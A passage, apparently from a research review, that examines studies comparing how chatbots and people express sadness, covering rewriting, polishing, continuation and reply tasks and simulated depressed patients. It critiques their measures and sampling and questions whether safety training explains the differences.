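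| Coupled expression | 321,248 (91.3%) | 2.5 | 6.2 | All posts outside the other three patterns |
| Strategic understatement | 20,223 (5.7%) | 1.7 | 10.0 | Simply told posts with very positive wording |
| Collapse | 8,040 (2.3%) | 0.9 | 10.0 | The most simply told posts with very positive wording |
| Strategic overstatement | 2,223 (0.6%) | 9.4 | 0.2 | Complex posts with very negative wording |

Kim interprets understatement as intense feeling expressed with little narrative structure, and told Dolan that people often described painful experiences in "calm, restrained, or indirect language". People do write like that, as the mother's passage about ironing school shirts was meant to illustrate. But the posts in Kim's understatement group are there because VADER scored their wording as very positive, which doesn't indicate restrained pain. A short, desperate post with a VADER-based score of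 0.2 and a complexity of 1 would go in the coupled group, because the two numbers are close.

Kim also reports almost no correlation between the two scores (0.009), so complex posts were about as positive or negative in wording as simple ones. This does not show that people wrote calmly about painful events, because the data include no measure of how painful the events were.

Kim had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 texts from a fixed prompt template and scored them in the same way. Each text can be plotted as a point on a square, with complexity on one axis and the VADER-based score on the other. Kim measured the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. For people, the area averaged 99.51 across 100 random samples of 1,000 posts, nearly the whole 10-by-10 square. For the chatbot, it was 58.68. The study's headline result is the ratio of these areas, which it reports as the chatbot's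 range being 1.70 times smaller.

The ratio describes how far the most unusual texts reach, not how often unusual texts occur (the tail rate). A few outlying points can stretch the band, and the thousands inside it have no effect. Kim also measured how evenly the texts were spread over a grid on the square, and the chatbot scored higher than people (5.10 against 4.65). Kim attributes this to people clustering in particular regions while the chatbot fills its smaller area more evenly.

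The ratio also doesn't show that the chatbot's emotional range was smaller. If its texts covered every possible VADER score but none had a complexity above 5.9, the area would still be about 59. The set-up makes something like this likely. Kim's complexity formula counts transitions and reinterpretations without dividing by the length of the post, so long posts tend to score higher. People had no length limit, and many wrote far more than the average of 460 words. The chatbot was limited to 600 tokens, or about 450 words, which would have made the highest complexity scores almost impossible to achieve.

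Kim also reports, less prominently, averages that bear more directly on sadness. The texts were split into three bands by the difference between their complexity and VADER-based scores, using the same cut-offs for people and the chatbot. The most negative texts tend to fall in the band where complexity is highest relative to the VADER-based score. In that band, the VADER-based score averaged 0.46 for people and 1.86 for the chatbot, equivalent to compound scores of −0.91 and −0.63. The chatbot's wording was therefore less negative in this band, as the dampening claim predicts. But long negative texts tend to get lower VADER scores than short ones, so the length limit could have produced some or all of this difference too.

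Kim lists safety filtering, the prompt, the text-generation settings and the training data as possible reasons for the narrower range, but did not test a base model and does not claim to have found the cause. Kim also warns against generalising from one model.

### Who wrote the human texts

Even with a better measure of emotion, posts from an advice forum would be hard for a chatbot to match. People who are content with their relationships have little reason to post there, so the forum attracts people in distress, whereas a chatbot writes because someone asked it to.

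An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 people are in despair about a relationship, and that 10% of them post about it, compared with 1% of the other 9,800. The forum then receives 20 despairing posts and 98 others, so about 17% of the posts are despairing, although only 2% of the people are in despair. A chatbot that wrote exactly like a randomly chosen person would produce despairing posts 2% of the time. Compared with the forum, it would seem to express extreme sadness about one-eighth as often as people do, even though nothing had dampened its writing.

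Which human writing makes the right comparison depends on what the researcher asked the chatbot to write. If the prompt is "write about your relationship", writing by the general public is the fairer comparison. If the prompt is "write a post for a relationship advice forum", the chatbot's posts should express despair as often as the forum's posts do, and a lower rate would be a real gap. Selection can also make human writing look milder than human feeling, because some bereaved people cannot bring themselves to write and moderators may delete the rawest posts.

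Another advantage of human collections is that they usually have many authors. Kim's posts presumably come from many thousands of people with different lives, while the chatbot's 1,000 texts came from one model and one prompt template. One person writing 1,000 posts from the same instructions would probably also cover a narrower range than the forum. The chatbot's texts could cover a wider range if each prompt described a different person and situation.

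Dinu and colleagues' design avoids most of these problems. Student volunteers did the same tasks as the models, so nobody took part because they were unhappy, and the models still gave more positive answers than the students did. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain every gap between people and chatbots, though it could explain much of any gap measured against a support forum.

### Matching topic, register and length

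The least careful comparisons produce the largest gaps. *EmoXpt* (2025) classed 72% of people's tweets about generative AI as negative, but only 10% of ChatGPT's responses on the subject. Most of the 62-point difference could arise because people often tweet to complain, whereas ChatGPT was answering as an assistant.

*When ELIZA meets therapists* matched roles more closely by comparing ChatGPT's responses with therapists' responses. ChatGPT's were still 1.04 standard deviations less negative and 0.92 more positive. So the gap remains when both write as helpers, though this result covers only ChatGPT writing as an assistant.

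ChatGPT's responses in that comparison were also nearly twice as long as the therapists', which inflated its word counts. ChatGPT used 2.56 times as many verbs as the therapists, but only 0.94 times as many after a correction for length. Length can distort VADER scores in the same way.

*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) compared human texts from social media and blogs with AI texts that were only about five words shorter on average. Even with length nearly matched, the AI texts scored as more positive on LIWC's Tone scale, though more positive words alone could have produced that result.

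The gap between chatbot and human writing also depends on register. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared seven instruct models with people on 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, using conversation, academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and news, with every text cut to about 400 tokens. No model matched people in any register, and the closest model varied by register. They did not measure emotion, but Mansfield and colleagues' results suggest that gaps in emotional expression also vary by register, since GPT-4o expressed approval twice as often as people overall and nearly four times as often in academic writing. The size of a gap in research papers is therefore a poor guide to its size in letters about a funeral.

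Nieth and colleagues point out a drawback of closer matching: a model that continues several hundred words of human writing can simply copy its register. Mansfield and colleagues' method matches topic, register and length very well, but if the first 500 words of a story are desolate, they may make the next 500 more desolate too. The method could therefore underestimate how mild GPT-4o's writing would be without a passage to continue. Nieth and colleagues instead describe the situation in the prompt, which leaves the tone to the model but gives less control over what it writes about.

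### From a gap to its cause

Suppose a researcher gave ordinary people and a chatbot the same detailed prompts for letters, matched the letters' lengths and had human readers score how sad they were. If fewer of the chatbot's letters were extremely sad, that would be good evidence that chatbots express less extreme sadness than people do, but it would not show which stage of training was responsible.

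In one news study, Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' base models wrote slightly more sad paragraphs than people. In the other, Rodrigues and colleagues' chatbots used significantly fewer sadness words than people in four of six conditions. This difference is what we would expect if post-training made models express less sadness, but the studies also used different languages, prompts, models and instruments, any of which could account for it.

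Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the fall in anger and sadness to alignment mechanisms that steer models away from upsetting material. Dinu and colleagues suggest that filtering out toxic and negative content made the models' answers more positive. They also found that ChatGPT's style was closer to the students' than other models' styles were, and suggest that RLHF may be one reason. On their account, post-training could make a chatbot's style more human while making its mood less so. Neither team compared a chatbot with its own base model, so these explanations are guesses.

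## Rewriting, continuing and answering the same human text

When researchers compare a chatbot's letters with letters by people, both the writers and the events they describe differ. A paired design removes both differences by giving the model a person's text and scoring its output against that same text. If a chatbot receives a mother's raw letter and returns a milder one, the gap can't be explained by a less painful subject or by human letters taken from an unhappy forum. Pairing also makes small changes easier to detect, because the large differences between writers cancel out.

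The model can rewrite the letter, continue it or answer it. A faithful rewrite should keep the mother's grief, and a continuation in her voice usually should too. An answer comes from somebody else, so her letter is a poor standard for how sad it should be.

Pairing has a trap of its own when researchers look only at the most emotional texts. Instruments such as VADER react to particular words, so two equally sad wordings of the same thought can get different scores. A tweet with a very negative score probably owes part of it to its exact wording, and almost any rewording will bring it back towards the average. If the scores of two faithful wordings correlate at *r* and have the same mean μ and the same spread, a tweet that first scored *x* will on average score

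$$
\mu + r\,(x - \mu)
$$

after rewording. With *r* = 0.8 and a mean of 0, tweets at −0.8 move to −0.64 and tweets at +0.8 move to +0.64, although nobody has dampened anything. Some mild tweets move outwards in the same process, so the spread of all the scores stays the same. A fall in the overall spread is therefore better evidence of dampening than a fall among the extreme texts alone.

### Rephrased tweets and product reviews

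Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal published a rewriting study, *Echoes of authenticity*, in PNAS Nexus in February 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions*, they had various AI models rephrase 50,000 tweets about climate change and scored both versions with standard sentiment tools. Strongly positive and strongly negative tweets both became more neutral, and Amazon product reviews shifted similarly. The researchers also tried several prompts and more advanced models, but the rewrites were still more neutral, even when the prompt explicitly asked the model to preserve the original sentiment.

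Safety training doesn't easily explain the shift in positive texts. There is no obvious reason why training a model on conversations with suicidal users would make it tone down an enthusiastic product review. If positive and negative texts moved equally far toward neutral, that would suggest a general tendency toward moderate wording.

The shift seems to have been uneven, at least in an earlier version of the research, which used GPT-4 to rephrase the tweets and VADER to score them. IT Brief UK's *Warwick study reveals sentiment shifts in text rewritten by AI* covered that version in October 2023. In Warwick Business School's *How Generative AI Distorts Human Sentiment*, Eshghi says that both positive and negative tweets moved towards neutral, but the shift was "more pronounced" for negative ones. Eshghi also says that sentiment varied less overall after rephrasing, which rewording alone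 would not produce.

Positive and negative tweets both became milder, but the negative ones shifted more. A habit of plain wording would be enough to explain the shift they share, because removing exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "very" weakens the VADER score of joyful and furious tweets alike. Safety training could account for the additional shift in negative tweets, but so could a default of sounding optimistic. The negative tweets also had further to move if they began further from neutral.

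Neither ScienceBlog nor Warwick Business School gives the size of the shift. With 50,000 pairs, an average change of less than 0.01 on VADER's scale from −1 to 1 would probably be statistically significant, so a significant shift could still be too small for a reader to notice.

Wang and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first is a predictive model that estimates the original tweet's sentiment from the rephrased version. ScienceBlog reports that it worked, so the rephrased tweets must have kept some trace of the original differences. The second, which showed promise, is to fine-tune the language model so that its rewrites keep more of the writer's emotion. Further training can apparently undo part of the dampening, but this doesn't show whether safety examples, style preferences or something else caused it.

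### What polishing removes

VADER's "negative" score does not distinguish hostility from sadness. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured several kinds of emotion separately. They collected messages that people had already rated for hostility, rudeness, distress and other qualities, and asked four open instruct models to polish each one before sending while keeping its meaning. As a control, they used translation software to turn every message into German and back, which changes the wording but isn't meant to improve the style. Classifiers trained on the human ratings then scored the old and new versions. Chen and Chen grouped the messages by the human ratings instead of the classifiers' own scores, which largely avoids regression to the mean.

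Llama 3.1 8B changed the most text, an average of 36% of each message. The table shows how much the classifiers' scores changed after Llama polished the messages, in standard deviations of the human ratings.

| Quality | Fifth of messages with the least of it | Fifth with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | −0.16 | −1.88 |
| Rudeness | −0.22 | −0.70 |
| Distress | +0.61 | +0.27 |

Polishing made the most hostile messages less hostile, as expected if chatbots dampen anger. But it made the most distressed messages read as slightly more distressed. The gap between calm and distressed writers narrowed because distress increased more in the calm writers' messages. A study that counted texts above a fixed distress threshold would probably have found more of them after polishing.

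Chen and Chen also tested the intensity of emotion in tweets. After Llama polished the tweets, the classifier's scores tracked the human ratings 93% as well as they had on the originals. The figure was also 93% after translation into German and back, so polishing weakened the match no more than ordinary rewording did. The other models' polishing had less effect, and Qwen3-14B shifted none of the average scores by more than 0.19 standard deviations.

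The request itself is a simple explanation for the loss of hostility. Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers from 65%, and people who ask for a polished message usually want those things gone. It rewrote "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to say that another incident was only a matter of time. The effect of safety training is easier to see in the refusals. Llama declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the hostility test, almost all of them at the hostile end, while the Qwen models hardly ever declined. Chen and Chen left the refused messages out of these comparisons.

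The mother's raw letter expresses both sadness and anger, and a model that behaved like Llama might keep the howling but soften the hatred. Because grief is often angry, readers could find the polished letter much tamer even if its sadness score had not changed.

The distress result needs some caution because it rests on 372 short essays reacting to news stories, and nobody asked human readers to judge the polished versions. A classifier trained on human writing may also misread a chatbot's, as Alsadhan's did. If Llama adds words that people use only when they are upset, the classifier will rate the text as more distressed than a reader might.

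Other evidence suggests that chatbots do add such words. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared people's edits of draft essays with edits by language models. The models' edits raised positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, whereas people's edits typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' apparently opposite finding. If a chatbot adds two positive words to a gloomy tweet for every negative one, VADER's single score will move closer to neutral even though the tweet now contains more negative words. Essays may also start with less emotion than tweets, which leaves more room to add it.

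Asking models to keep the original tone gives mixed results. Chen and Chen told three of their models to preserve the writer's exact attitude and emotional intensity. One model did not comply, and where a model did, it was by barely changing the text. They also found a limit to the kind of repair Wang and colleagues proposed. A classifier retrained on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility, because Llama had turned messages of quite different hostility into nearly the same text, which no later correction can separate.

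### Continuing a post as its author

Dampened emotion is harder to attribute to the task when a model continues a text than when it polishes one, because a request to polish can be taken as a request to tone the text down. Xu and colleagues gave four models from 2024 (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku) 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit texts about climate change. For the continuation task, they prompted the model to assume it was the author and expand the passage. For the reply task, they sent the post without instructions. A classifier then labeled each original and output as neutral or as one of six emotions.

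On Reddit, the classifier labelled only 13% of Gemma's continuations of sad posts as sad. Joy carried over even less often, at 10%, so the figure for sadness doesn't show on its own that Gemma dampens sadness in particular. Anger and fear carried over more often, at 34% and 38%. Only 40% of the continuations of neutral posts were labelled neutral, so Gemma sometimes added emotion as well as removing it.

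These percentages also have no human baseline. A person mourning a dead coral reef may well go on to blame an oil company, and the classifier would then record a change from sadness to anger. Without the original writers' own continuations, which Mansfield and colleagues had, nobody can tell whether 13% is low.

Xu and colleagues also compared average scores for each emotion, treating the classifier's confidence as a measure of intensity. They conclude that the models' writing is generally less intense than people's. Sadness contributes little to that conclusion, because it varied less across the human and model texts than any other emotion on both platforms.

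The detailed comparisons appear to contain an error. The seven patterns of results for Twitter are identical to the seven for Reddit, but they are listed beside different emotions. If the Reddit labels are right, none of the eight sets of model output (four models, two tasks) was significantly less sad than the original posts, and both of Claude's were sadder. If the Twitter labels are right, two of the eight, the continuations by Gemma and Llama 3.3, were less sad. Neither reading gives much support to the idea that the models suppress sadness in particular, though climate posts are a poor place to look for despair.

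An early version of the paper reported that Gemma amplified anger, and the discussion in the published version still says that Gemma's continuations shifted most emotions towards anger. Yet the published comparisons never show Gemma's text as angrier than the originals on average. Both could be true, since anger can become the likeliest label for more texts while the average anger score falls. But a post-trained model that adds anger to other people's posts does not fit well with the idea that training suppresses all negative emotions.

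### Replies and the helper's role

In the reply task, more than half of Gemma's answers to posts in each emotional category were neutral, including its answers to joyful posts. Across the models, replies tended to be more neutral than continuations. An earlier study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), found that models' replies to tweets followed the mood of the tweet but scored more positive on VADER.

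Such replies fit the role of a helper and shouldn't be counted as suppressed sadness. If the mother sent her letter to a friend, the friend might write back: "I'm so sorry. I'm bringing soup over at six, and you don't have to talk." That reply is far calmer than the letter, but nobody would conclude that something had flattened the friend's emotions. People don't expect a helper to sound bereaved, and they might find a reply as desperate as the letter alarming or selfish. A chatbot that has learned the helper's role from human examples would write calm replies even if its developer had never given it any safety examples.

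It is fairer to compare chatbots with people writing in the same role. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) compared human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Both sets were mostly neutral, ChatGPT's somewhat more so. Much of the calm in a chatbot's replies therefore comes from the task of answering questions. The role probably does not explain all of it, given the gap between ChatGPT and therapists in *When ELIZA meets therapists*.

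A calm reply can still be bad if its encouragement jars with the other person's distress. Almajed and ALdayel (2025) studied such replies in *Incongruent Positivity*. Such a reply can be *dismissive*, treating the person as overreacting; *minimising*, offering generic advice that makes the problem seem small; or *unrealistic*, promising that belief in oneself will fix everything. The researchers took 379 posts from Reddit forums about grief and stress, which they called severe, and 366 from forums giving general and relationship advice, which they called mild. They paired each post's highest-ranked human reply with one from Llama 3.2 1B. Trained annotators then labelled both replies.

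For severe posts, the annotators judged 15.4% of the model's replies dismissive, against 7.0% of people's, and 33.0% minimising, against 26.8%. They judged 20.0% of the model's replies free of all three faults, against 76.1% of people's, but these figures are inconsistent with the fault rates. The model's three fault rates total 48.9%, so at least 51% of its replies should have been free of faults. People's minimising rate alone means that no more than 73% of their replies could have been. If the fault rates are right, people still did better, but by much less than the fault-free figures suggest.

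The annotators also often disagreed about severe posts. Their agreement on misplaced positivity, corrected for chance, was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.88 for mild posts. They agreed somewhat better on which reply offered more emotional relief. For severe posts they chose the human reply 50.1% of the time and the model's 1.6%, while for mild posts they chose the model's 65.8% of the time. The model was at a disadvantage because Reddit users had already voted the human replies to the top and because it had only one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

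People who answered severe posts more often mentioned similar experiences of their own. Some of the sadness in human replies comes from these personal losses, as when a member of a grief forum writes "I lost my son in March and I still can't open his door." A chatbot can't truthfully write that, so one that avoids inventing personal experiences will express less sadness.

Training examples matter too, even without a safety component. Almajed and ALdayel fine-tuned two larger models on 1,047 supportive replies that showed a moderate or strong emotional reaction, and separately on 1,047 that showed little or none. After training on the emotional examples, the models gave more minimising replies, reaching 62% for one model on mild posts. Training on the unemotional examples led to more replies free of misplaced positivity. An imperfect classifier labelled the models' replies, so the exact percentages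 are uncertain. Still, examples of warm support apparently taught the models to reassure people too quickly, which is also the problem with the flattened funeral letter.

### A default tone or a lost ability

If chatbots sound calm because they are playing the role of a helper, a different instruction should change how they sound. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tested this with two small instruct models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B. They sent each model Reddit-style messages from seven categories (six emotions and neutral) and collected its replies with no system prompt, with the prompt "You are very emotional," and with an instruction to remain calm and composed. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then judged which emotion each reply expressed.

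They report recall, the share of sad messages that received a sad reply, and precision, the share of sad replies that answered sad messages. Dividing recall by precision gives the total number of sad replies per sad message in the test. The last column here shows that number per 100 sad messages.

| Model and system prompt | Recall | Precision | Sad replies per 100 sad messages |
|---|---|---|---|
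| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.56 | 0.50 | 112 |
| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 0.95 | 0.15 | 651 |
| Qwen3-4B, calm | 0.51 | 0.43 | 120 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, none | 0.49 | 0.50 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, emotional | 0.82 | 0.15 | 562 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, calm | 0.51 | 0.44 | 116 |

Adding four words to the system prompt made sad replies nearly six times as common. Most of the additional sad replies went to people who were not sad, so the prompt made the models' replies sadder in general rather than more sensitive to people's sadness. The calm prompt changed little, which suggests that the models were already close to calm by default. Zhang and Zhong describe this default as a professional tone that suppresses negative emotions. It suppressed anger more than sadness. With no system prompt, about half of the sad messages got a sad reply, but fewer than a fifth of the angry ones got an angry reply.

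The models could also still detect emotion. Zhang and Zhong trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the emotion of a user's message from a model's internal activity. In all seven models they tested, the probes were slightly more accurate on the instruct version than on the base version when the instruct version received messages in its usual chat format. Probe accuracy doesn't measure what emotion a model will express in its writing.

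These results are much better explained by chatbots having a restrained tone by default than by their having lost the ability to write sad language. They also weaken *Eeyore*'s argument that prompting cannot overcome a chatbot's restraint, at least for sad language in general. But they do not rule out safety training as a cause, because overriding a tone with an instruction does not show where the tone came from. Safety examples could have helped to set the default, and so could a developer's style rules or ordinary examples of helpful answers.

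The experiment also doesn't measure how extreme the sadness was, because Qwen3-32B chose a category for each reply without rating its strength. The categories are rough too, since in Zhang and Zhong's own illustration the message labelled as sad tells someone that they are amazing. Both models were also still answering as assistants. Telling an assistant to be emotional is different from asking it to write as a person who sees no way out, and a model could express plenty of sympathetic sorrow without expressing that person's despair.

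## Chatbots asked to speak as depressed patients

Researchers now build chatbots that play patients so that trainee therapists can practice before they meet people in crisis. These simulators are a strong test of the claim that safety training dampens expressed sadness, because their instructions call for severe distress. A chatbot may reply calmly to a grieving user because calm is helpful, but that wouldn't explain why a chatbot sounds calm when told to play a severely depressed patient.

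### Eeyore and an untested claim

Liu and colleagues made Eeyore by retraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already post-trained. They gathered 3,042 conversations related to depression from four public collections: counselling transcripts, motivational interviews, chats in which crowdworkers sought emotional support, and Reddit discussions. They paired each conversation with a psychological profile of the person seeking help. The profile of one client, Jill, lists severe hopelessness, guilt and suicidal thoughts, along with moderate withdrawal from her family and medium resistance to support.

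In the supervised stage, the model learned to write each client's side of the conversation from the profile. Two rounds of DPO followed, one on pairs of answers that a model had ranked and one on a smaller set that experts had ranked. Experts also checked the traits extracted from the conversations and helped refine the profiles. The finished model used more authentic language and followed the profiles more closely than GPT-4o with the best available prompting methods.

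Eeyore and GPT-4o differ in size, developer, training and prompts, so this result can't show what limited GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues did not test a base model or a version of Llama without safety training. Just before blaming safety for the limits of general-purpose models, they cite a review by Haltaufderheide and Ranisch (2024). *The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare* reviewed 53 records on medical uses of language models and the ethical problems these raise, and included no experiment on depressive speech. Hoang and colleagues repeat the safety claim based on Liu and colleagues' paper, but they tested only instruct models, so none of the three papers tested the claim.

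### Simulated patients turn positive early

Hoang and colleagues' benchmark, PSI-Bench, measures how simulated patients differ from people. It uses 1,398 of Eeyore's conversations, leaving out the Reddit discussions. For each, a simulator played the client and another language model played the counsellor, for at most 16 turns.

The researchers tested seven models, each with two prompting methods. The first, *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024), uses cognitive behavioural therapy to describe how the patient's beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviour are connected. The second, Roleplay-doh, turns experts' feedback into written rules and checks each reply against them. The ranges in this table cover all 14 combinations of model and method.

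| Level | Measure | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Turn | Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
| Dialogue | Depressive words per 1,000 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1–4.6 |
| Population | Standard deviation of vocabulary variety | 23.8 | 6.9–9.8 |

Twelve of the 14 simulators used depressive words at a lower rate than people did, but their messages were so long that the average message contained roughly three to thirteen times as many depressive words as a person's. Whether the simulators seem to dampen sadness therefore depends on whether we measure depressive words as a share of all words or count them per message.

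A language model also labelled each message positive, negative or neutral. Simulated patients' messages were mostly negative at first, more so than people's, but positive messages had increased sharply by the fourth turn. People's moods changed more slowly, and 30–50% of their messages were neutral at each turn. Hoang and colleagues found a similar difference in how clients talked about their problems. More than 40% of people's messages showed them stuck in their problems throughout the 16 turns, whereas simulated patients began moving on to reflection and new insight by about the third turn.

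The models could voice negative feelings, but they didn't sustain them. Safety training might cause the early recovery by teaching models to steer dark conversations towards hope. The counsellor might also contribute, since the simulated patients talked to a language model, while the people in the original conversations talked to other people. The pattern persisted when Hoang and colleagues used a different model as the counsellor, but they did not try a human one. Their three labels also don't record intensity, so PSI-Bench doesn't show how often extreme sadness occurred.

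The large difference in variety is in vocabulary rather than emotion. The measure is the average number of words a speaker uses before repetition lowers the share of different words to 72%. In human conversations this took 66 words on average, so a person who sent 16 messages of 18 words each would complete only four or five such runs. A simulated patient would complete many more, which makes the score steadier, so some of the extra spread among people is probably noise.

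The people in PSI-Bench are also stand-ins for patients. Two-thirds of the conversations are crowdworkers' support chats, and some of the others are acted. If people in treatment for depression sound bleaker than these crowdworkers and actors, the benchmark underestimates how much milder the simulators sound than real patients.

### The effect of the prompting method

Hoang and colleagues also scored each simulator's overall similarity to people from 0 to 100. PATIENT-Ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven models and practically tied with it on the seventh, for an average lead of 8 points. Using a larger model from the same family raised the score in only one of four comparisons, by less than 4 points, and lowered it in the other three. The prompting method therefore mattered more than model size, but not more than the choice of model in general, since the best and worst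 models were 15 points apart under PATIENT-Ψ and 22 under Roleplay-doh.

The scores for positive and negative mood are more relevant here. PATIENT-Ψ came closer to people with all seven models, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 65 to 81. The model's safety training was the same at both scores, so the prompt can account for much of a simulator's unrealistic mood. PATIENT-Ψ with this Llama model also ranked first overall, without the retraining that Liu and colleagues used to turn the same model into Eeyore. However, PSI-Bench did not test Eeyore.

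Twenty mental health professionals then compared pairs of simulated conversations. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time, though Hoang and colleagues used only pairs at least four ranks apart. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished, too self-aware and too quick to propose solutions. Because they saw only the first three patient messages, their choices provide little evidence about the shift to positive mood by the fourth.

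An articulate patient can express more sadness than an inarticulate one yet seem less depressed. Suppose a counsellor asks two patients how their week has been. One says, "I've been carrying an overwhelming sense of hopelessness, and I notice I'm withdrawing from people who care about me." The other says, "Dunno. Same. I was going to do the washing." The first answer would score higher on most measures of sadness, but a clinician might worry more about the second patient.

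### TalkDep's twelve patients

If safety training mainly removes extreme distress, chatbots should become less convincing as the depression they portray gets more severe. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) published ratings that seem to fit this prediction. They worked with three clinical psychologists to design 12 patients, three at each of four levels of severity. Each patient's description contained a biography, up to four main symptoms, a way of speaking and a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. The prompt also included example conversations, which another model had checked against the intended severity.

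Two other psychologists talked to every patient and rated it from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the four qualities related to depression:

| Severity | Emotional consistency | Symptom realism | Engagement | Cognitive load and style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.83 | 4.17 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Mild | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| Moderate | 3.83 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
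| Severe | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The average falls steadily, but by only a quarter of a point between minimal and severe. Each level has 24 ratings (three patients, four qualities and two raters), so the difference would disappear if six of the severe ratings were one point higher. It could easily be chance, since there are 20 ways to label three of these six patients minimal and the other three severe, and in 6 of them the minimal group would average at least a quarter of a point higher.

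In the two columns most relevant to the dampening claim, symptom realism was the same for minimal and severe patients, and emotional consistency was slightly higher for severe ones. The decline comes entirely from lower ratings for engagement and for cognitive load and processing style. Wang and colleagues point out that severely depressed people do engage less and think more slowly, so these lower ratings may reflect an accurate portrayal. The psychologists also rated the severe patients as more human, with an average of 4.17 compared with 3.33 for the minimal ones. There were too few patients and raters to draw firm conclusions from either pattern, but the ratings don't support the idea that simulators fail at severe depression in particular.

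### Too many symptoms and too little variety

*The Average Patient* (2026), a much larger study, compares 17 instruct models with real respondents on several questionnaires. One is the PHQ-9, which measures how often a person has had each of nine depression symptoms. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers told the models how severe their depression was and asked them to answer in character.

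| Severity the model was given | Matching PHQ-9 range | Models' median score |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 |

The models exaggerated every level of depression except severe, where they still scored close to the maximum of 27. Among those with high totals, 84–100% of simulated patients, depending on the model, reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 42% of real respondents. The models also exaggerated when they described symptoms in interviews, which is closer to expressing despair than ticking "nearly every day" is. When the researchers gave models a real person's symptoms to talk about, human raters overestimated the frequency of symptoms present on "several days" in 75% of cases.

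The share reporting thoughts of death or self-harm depended heavily on how the patients were described. It fell to 32–72% with TalkDep's descriptions and to 0–20% with intake forms from CACTUS, a collection of fictional counselling clients. A researcher who tested only the CACTUS clients might have concluded that safety training stopped these models from mentioning suicide, but the same models mentioned it almost every time under a different description.

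In interviews with simulated patients given only a severity level, the cloud platform's guardrail filter deleted 79% of Llama 3.3's answers to the question about suicidal thoughts, including denials that repeated the question's wording. If the researchers hadn't checked for this, they might have made a similar mistake by attributing the missing answers to the model's training.

Simulated patients did lack variety. Two real respondents with the same total score differed 1.5 to 11 times as much as two simulated patients did, depending on the model and questionnaire. A person who scores 18 on the PHQ-9 might have six symptoms nearly every day and the other three not at all, while a typical simulated patient with that score has all nine at a middling level. This is a kind of flattening, since the worst symptoms are less severe, but the total score is no lower.

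*The Average Patient* offers an explanation for the lack of variety that does not depend on safety training. It sets a limit on how much simulated patients can differ:

$$
V \leq D + \sum_k R_k
$$

Here *V* is the variety in whole sets of answers, measured in bits. *D* is the information that the patient descriptions contribute to the answers, and *R_k* is the randomness left in the answer to question *k* once the description is fixed. A description that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits, so the remaining variety must come from randomness. But the models' answers had only 0.29–0.73 bits of variety per question, compared with 1.15–1.51 for real respondents with the same totals. Post-training may make the models' answers this predictable, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

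Interviews with models given real symptom profiles recovered half to two-thirds of the variety in those profiles. Much of the earlier lack of variety was therefore due to a lack of variety in the instructions.

Two studies of simulated patients' emotions also found no lack of sadness. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) reports significant sadness and little positive emotion in simulated patients with major depression under all seven conditions tested. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered the questions clinicians had asked actors playing patients with breathing problems. An emotion classifier labelled 8.5% of the actors' answers as sad. The models' share was 5.3 percentage points higher on average, and their share of fearful answers was 6.9 points higher than the actors'.

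Most models gave longer answers than the actors, which leaves more room for emotional words. But GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter than the actors', and its share of sad answers was still nearly 8 percentage points higher. The result is evidence against a general tendency for chatbots to play patients as too cheerful. It provides little evidence about extreme sadness, because a patient with a cough rarely needs to express despair.

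### Data, prompts and cooperative habits

The faults that remain are early recovery, polished speech and lack of variety, and safety training is only one possible cause of them.

The models may have seen too little speech by real patients. Therapy sessions are confidential, and even Hoang and colleagues had to use stand-ins. One expert interviewed for *PATIENT-Ψ* described what patients actually say as "very messy". A model that learned about depression mostly from articles and symptom lists could well produce patients who have every textbook symptom and describe them all fluently. None of these studies examined pretraining data, so this is a plausible guess.

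There is more direct evidence that prompts matter. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated clients who confide too readily, accept the therapist's view without resistance and resolve their main problem within one session. It attributes these faults to profiles that don't explain how the client's problems arose, and to simulators that treat every secret as equally easy to tell. *CARE-Bench* (2025) tested whether it helped to have psychologists write principles for each client's behaviour. With the same underlying model, the principles raised ratings for staying in role and for challenging the counsellor, but only by about a quarter of a point.

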